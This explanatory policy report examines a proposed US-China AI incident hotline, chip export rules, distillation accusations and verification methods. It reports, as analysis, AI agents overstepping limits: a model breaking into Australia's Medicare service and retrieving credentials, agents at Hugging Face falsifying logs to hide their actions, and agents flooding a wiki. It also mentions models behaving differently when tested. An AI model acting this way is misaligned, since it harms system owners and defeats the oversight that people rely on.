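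The government that receives a notice will want to know whether the agent is still running, what it changed and which passwords to replace. Karson and Koh would limit the exchange to technical facts and exclude intelligence and arguments about AI policy. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The two governments could agree to use a report only to contain the incident, though neither could check that the other was complying.

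### The Medicare case, date by date

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model, which lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products, broke into a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the model had trouble finding the answer, it found a way into non-public parts of the service. OpenAI has found no evidence that it opened anyone's medical records.

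Most of the dates below come from government emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts them in chronological order. The 1 September meeting comes from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays Guardian Australia's reporting. The last column describes a hypothetical case in which Washington and Canberra had a channel like the one planned between Washington and Beijing, and OpenAI had to report to Washington.

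| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a channel could have carried |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gets into the service. Nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government notices. | Nothing, unless Australia had spotted an intruder and asked Washington about it. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing old training and test runs. | A first notice with the service, the date, a contact, and word that the breach was accidental. |
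| 1 September | Sam Altman meets Australia's deputy prime minister, and the breach does not come up. | Answers to Australia's questions about the August notice. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips. | Any remaining technical detail, sent to an official already working on the case. |
| 15 September | Services Australia, which runs the portal, confirms the flaw, informs the cyber intelligence agency and takes the portal offline. | Corrections, and confirmation that the flaw is closed. |
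| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out. | Nothing new, since they could have known in August. |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. It was already 19 June in Australia when the break-in happened, so the actual gap was just under 83 days. By the article's count, a channel could have got the news to Australia about 29 days sooner, on 12 August instead of 10 September. The first 55 days passed before OpenAI is known to have recorded the breach, and only better detection could have shortened them. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff for an urgent review. If so, that monitoring would help Australia more than a hotline would.

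ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". That is a good reason to delay a full account, but not a first warning. Even after the extra weeks, the email was not fully accurate. OpenAI wrote in it that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but later listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. A channel should therefore let the sender give an incomplete notice quickly and correct it later.

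The Australian side was slow too. Staff checked the mailbox once a day, and it tended to attract hoaxes. They saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, took until the fifth day to confirm the flaw, and classed the impact as low. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right address, and that OpenAI's had not met these requirements, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Of the three requirements, getting the address right is the easiest to fix.

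Chan's threshold would probably have excluded this case, because the model caused no serious physical or economic harm. Yet *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that within two weeks of the email, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had complained to Altman and announced an investigation. The investigation will also cover why government systems missed the intrusion. A similar discovery between rival countries could cause a much bigger row, so there is good reason to let technical staff report break-ins that do little damage.

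### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose a Chinese laboratory is testing an agent whose task is to collect data on drug doses. The agent gets into an Ohio hospital's network, and two hours later its commands crash the patient records system. The hospital starts turning ambulances away. Unlike in the Medicare case, the victim notices first, so the US government would have to use the channel to ask about the incident before China could admit the laboratory's role.

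By the third hour, the hospital's security staff have traced the commands to a rented server in a third country and told federal officials. The officials send Beijing the server's address, a description of the commands and the times they were sent, and ask whether any Chinese developer recognises them. The CAC asks the large laboratories. In the fifth hour, one of them finds matching logs and stops the agent. An hour later, Beijing confirms this and sends a list of the files the agent changed and the passwords it used, so the hospital knows what to repair.

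One hospital may be less critical than the infrastructure Sisson compares with nuclear command systems. But if patients were in danger, both leaders should hear about it from their own officials before they hear it from the press.

This timetable is optimistic because it assumes that someone answers at night, that both sides use the same format and that Chinese laboratories must search their logs when asked. If the laboratory moved at the speed of the Medicare case, it would discover its mistake after about eight weeks and tell someone four weeks later. By then Washington might have publicly blamed China for an attack on a hospital.

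If an American company's AI agent shut down a hospital in Chengdu, the Chinese authorities would probably learn of it within hours because of China's reporting rules. Beijing would ask Washington about the incident, and the State Department would have to find out which company was responsible. It could ask CAISI to call the laboratories, but CAISI's agreements with them cover testing models before release, not emergencies.

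An open-weight model would make either case harder. If a criminal had downloaded Kimi K3 and was running it on his own computers, Moonshot would have no logs to search. Beijing could truthfully answer that no Chinese laboratory was operating the agent, but Washington might not believe it.

### Why the channel might fail, and the proposed remedies

It may be hard to work out whose agent caused an incident. OpenAI's agents collected data from another Australian agency through third-party browsing and download services, so their traffic may not have looked like OpenAI's. VOA reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to hide their actions. Karson and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel and have governments deal with clearly hostile state attacks elsewhere. This would let technical staff start repairs before anyone had agreed on blame. In the hospital case,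 though, the Americans need to know whose agent it is so that the owner can stop it. The two governments could agree that a government that says "it is ours" is not admitting intent.

False alarms would waste time and could make officials ignore a real warning. Karson and Koh propose three tiers of use and a standard template, which could draw on work such as the OECD's common reporting framework. A good template would require the sender to separate confirmed facts from suspicions. Karson and Koh also want regular exchanges in quiet periods, which would teach staff on each side what a normal message from the other looks like.

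A real accident can still look like an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government could assure the other that an AI agent found in the other's sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed an AI version of the 1971 US-Soviet accidents agreement. In one of his examples, an American autonomous system loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military needs to tell China's military that the system's actions are unintended. He suggests that each side could also notify the other of major AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, which goes well beyond anything Trump and Xi have agreed to.

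Ruhl cites a 2020 call as evidence that calls can help. The Pentagon had learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise American attack, and General Mark Milley reportedly used the defence telephone link to tell his counterpart that none was coming. Reassurance is less convincing after an AI agent has caused a hospital to lose its records, because an attacker would also claim it was an accident. Stopping the agent and handing over the passwords it had used would be better evidence, since an attacker would normally want to keep its access.

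Companies may prefer to keep incidents quiet. In September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Governments also have reasons to keep incidents secret, because an account of how an agent got into one hospital's systems could help a rival get into others.

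OpenAI's disclosure framework has a "Slow Track" for cases that affect third parties, with an initial public notice as soon as possible. Governments could likewise report an incident within hours but withhold the method until the victim had fixed the flaw. Karson and Koh would make the channel voluntary. That should make it easier for both governments to accept, but it would also let them leave out the most embarrassing incidents. A domestic duty to report would at least stop a company from deciding alone to withhold an incident. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the reasons to doubt that the two sides would use the alert system effectively.

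China has left American military calls unanswered before, so Karson and Koh would put civilian agencies at both ends of the channel, use it routinely and include provisions for renewing it. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose combining notification procedures with a standing dialogue modelled on the maritime talks. Officials would also use the dialogue to agree on definitions and review incidents. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) suggest that both sides might promise to contact each other outside scheduled meetings if something urgent happens.

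None of this would force an official to reply, but a written message would at least arrive even if the recipient had orders not to talk. The system could send an automatic receipt, and if no person replied within an hour, the sender could try a second contact, such as the other country's computer emergency team. These steps would also help when the delay isn't political. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread for a day and a half, although nobody there was trying to ignore the company.

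## Chip controls, accusations of model copying and the problem of verification

Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the AI talks, are also on opposite sides of a dispute over chips. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. The department's export control bureau wrote the rule with the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). The Treasury was probably working on it when Bessent told his New York audience, six days before its release, that he expected to exchange best practices on AI with China.

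### What the chip rule restricts

Older American controls mainly covered the shipment of chips. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a Malaysian data centre, send its training data over the internet and download the finished model, without any chip entering China. AFP describes a large grey market in such rentals. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything.

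Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it about 15,800 units. The limit is therefore equivalent to roughly 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from TechCrunch.

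Seven hundred and fifty chips are too few to train a flagship model. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second during training, they would need almost 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Chinese companies can still rent enough chips for experiments and smaller models.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule closes some loopholes. An operator cannot avoid it by splitting work between two linked data centres, because their capacity is counted together. A Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is based in China. An owner who bought chips to serve other customers needs a licence before using them to serve Chinese ones. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must also look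 into a data centre's customers and, if the operator won't provide enough information, resolve the problem before shipping. Most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also now need a licence unless the buyer is an American company.

Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and BIS will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule may also face legal problems. WilmerHale points out that BIS earlier supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress.

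If BIS enforces the rule strictly, the effect could be large. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times. Moonshot is particularly exposed because it prefers overseas providers. If it loses them all, it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to people familiar with the company quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Paul Triolo told VOA that other Chinese developers use more domestic hardware, and that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Huawei's chips can sustain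 long training runs.

Direct sales have also shrunk. Bessent said on 20 November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive had said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

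### Beijing's response and the trade truce

China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the rule broke an understanding, because the published results of the May and September meetings contain no promise about chips. The closest public commitment is an American decision to suspend the extension of export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) lists this suspension among the measures that both governments prolonged in November. The suspension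 concerns a different rule, although Beijing could reasonably say that the new rule goes against the spirit of that commitment.

China then did very little. A week after its threat, it extended the suspension of its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment. The suspension was about to expire, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told Bloomberg that China was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted.

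That may have been hard to tell from outside. In the week after the summit, the Commerce Department blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia, including an Alibaba subsidiary, over the risk that they would divert chips. Alibaba denied that the subsidiary had ever done so, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. On the same day, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of chip sales to China. Trump had lobbied for his return.

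The truce dates from the presidents' meeting in South Korea in October 2025. It brought tariff relief and a pause in new Chinese export controls on rare earths, both of which expire on 10 January 2027. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China has also extended the suspension of its ban on exporting critical minerals to the US until 27 January. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The deadlines for the truce, the minerals suspension and the data centre licences all fall within six weeks early next year, and any of them could start a quarrel between the people who also run the AI talks.

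China is building its own export controls. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited or restricted exports, and required companies to register exports of these technologies in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds that the draft covers frontier models, parts of cybersecurity and the detection of AI-generated content. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to license a detection tool to an American partner might therefore have to ask Beijing first.

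### The distillation dispute

Companies openly use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, to make smaller versions of their own large models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The report accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, from American models. It described "transfer stations", resellers that hide who is using the models. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the extraction, but did not claim that Beijing had ordered it.

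Part of the advisory's account conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies write that by mid-2025 DeepSeek had used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in January 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The two American models could have contributed to later updates, but not to the original R1. The agencies also published no logs that outsiders could check.

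The best evidence for the general accusation comes from the Chinese side. Someone familiar with Z.ai told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The source is anonymous, but better safeguards would be unlikely to delay a company that did not depend on distillation. Anthropic has counted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it links to suspected distillation campaigns, though the companies it accuses are its competitors. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

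China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry also defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. It had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The denial and the defense are compatible, but the defense would matter little if Chinese companies had not been distilling American models. The foreign ministry was milder and added that the two major AI powers should cooperate more, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

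Bessent said sanctions and blacklisting would be "on the table" when distillation amounted to theft, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The administration has at times held back to protect relations with Beijing. In June it delayed blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, although a panel of government agencies had approved blacklisting them, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

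The countermeasures could make safety testing harder. The three agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. Foreign safety testers, like distillers, send large numbers of systematic questions, so a company might mistake them for distillers and return altered answers. Chen and Li also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. A Chinese institute has little chance of testing an American model before release if even a close ally cannot always do so.

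### Charges of hacking with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that Claude had done most of the work. China rejected the accusation. A year later Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, but the Reuters account of his remarks included no examples. Hackers may find both American and Chinese models useful, and the 2025 case shows that we can infer little about who is using a model from the nationality of the company that made it.

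Beijing makes similar charges. In April 2025, police in Harbin accused three employees of the US National Security Agency of hacking computer systems at the Asian Winter Games, and Chinese specialists claimed that the attackers had used AI. Neither country has published evidence that would settle these cases, so an incident channel would have to operate while each side suspects the other.

### Whether to talk at all

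American opponents of cooperation fear that China would gain useful knowledge from it or time to catch up. The congressional committee that attacked the nuclear laboratory exchanges in the 1990s raised the first concern, and VOA reports that Trump does not want to share the American lead. The danger depends on what information the two countries share. An agent's commands and the time of a break-in would not help China train a better model, but a method for making agents more reliable might.

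The United States delayed the DeepSeek listing to avoid friction, which gives the argument about time some support. But it imposed the chip rule days before a summit, so talks do not seem to restrain it for long. Amodei would keep the controls while negotiating, rather than choose between the two.

China's ministries make the opposite argument, that the controls damage the cooperation both countries say they want. The experts cited by Chen and Li add that political mistrust could spread to safety evaluation. This is plausible, and the 2024 Geneva talks showed how easily chip restrictions can take over a discussion of risk. But the argument also serves Beijing's interest in getting the chips. Offering a specific safety measure in return for looser controls would show how much Beijing values that exchange, but it has never publicly done so.

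Others think the two subjects can be kept separate. Bessent said that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that China was keeping the chip dispute from affecting the truce, while keeping the option to escalate if Washington's next step went further. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thought the modest September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear, but that talks could still help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also quoted by VOA, called a conversation about risks "the low-hanging fruit".

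So far, the events of November only weakly support this last group. Trump and Xi met even though the chip rule took effect that day. But a summit is harder to cancel than lower-level talks, and there is no public confirmation that the lower-level AI talks due that month took place.

### What each side could check

A promise about AI is worth more if the other side can verify it. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres. Some, such as satellite images and energy monitoring, don't need the suspected country's permission. Inspections need its consent, and checks built into chips need rules about hardware. The table applies the same distinction to chips, training runs and model tests.

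| | Possible without the other side's help | Possible with cooperation or new equipment | No reliable method yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Find large data centres from images and power use; trace sales of American chips | Count chips on site; check their location remotely | Finding small hidden clusters |
| Training runs | Estimate the largest run a site could support | Compare chip records with the developer's records | Showing that no run took place on unmonitored chips |
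| Model tests | Test published open-weight models | Test closed models under agreed conditions | Showing that a model is not hiding an ability |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes no more than one millisecond, the chip must be within 100 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Location checks would help against smuggling but not against remote rental, because a customer in Beijing can use a chip in a permitted location.

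China would also have to trust the chip. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed compulsory location tracking for chips. Beijing views such tracking by Washington much as Pakistan viewed American nuclear locks, which it feared contained a kill switch.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, and developers would keep records of how they trained it. An inspector could later match a snapshot to a run and repeat part of the training to see whether the records were genuine. Inspectors would also need to track the chip supply, since a developer could do forbidden training on unregistered chips.

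Even a perfect record of computing power would not identify every dangerous model. Distillation lets a developer reach a given ability with less computing, so a rule that applied only above a certain amount might cover a model but not its distilled copy. By pushing Chinese training onto domestic chips, the American chip controls may both slow it down and make it harder to observe. American exporters can demand the customer records of rented data centres in Malaysia, but not those of a Huawei cluster inside China.

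Model tests are unequal for a different reason. Anyone, including the US government, can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it. American laboratories keep their best models closed and restrict access from China, so Chinese evaluators would need those laboratories' cooperation. They would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. A cryptographic fingerprint of the model's files could confirm that, but it could not show whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

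### Research on what the two countries could discuss

Two studies from 2025 looked for subjects on which rivals could work together. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Saad Siddiqui, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues compared more than 40 government and company documents from the two countries in their original languages. They sorted them by type of risk and method of governance, using an adapted version of an existing archive of AI policies. They found strong or moderate overlap on algorithmic transparency, system reliability, involving many groups in governance, and using AI to improve safety.

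This is a good way to choose a first agenda, because officials can start from words their own governments have already used. It is weaker evidence of what they would agree to do, because two documents can both ask for "reliable" AI when one uses the word for AI that gives correct answers and the other for AI that foreigners cannot cut off. American policy has also changed a great deal since Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, so overlap with older American texts may now be of little use.

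Ben Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues favour cooperation on verification methods and shared protocols. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, they consider whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They draw on past cooperation on strategic technologies and current US-China research, but their conclusions are reasoned judgements because they did not run joint projects and measure what leaked. Their preference for verification makes sense, because both sides can more easily trust a device they have both designed and inspected. A joint test for biological weapons skills, by contrast, could reveal what a model knows and how to extract it.

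*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (July 2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, draws on expert interviews and earlier research to examine verification of AI development and deployment on thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely independent layers: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. A government might defeat one layer, but would find it harder to defeat all six undetected. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested against attempts to break it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, published the same year by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion and said that even an urgent, well-funded effort would probably take several years.

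Some joint work could start without that equipment. American and Chinese testers could download the same open-weight model, give it the same tasks and measure how often it stops when told to. Since both would have the model's files, each side could repeat the other's experiment without opening its data centres to the other or changing its chip policy. If their results differed, they would at least have something specific to discuss.
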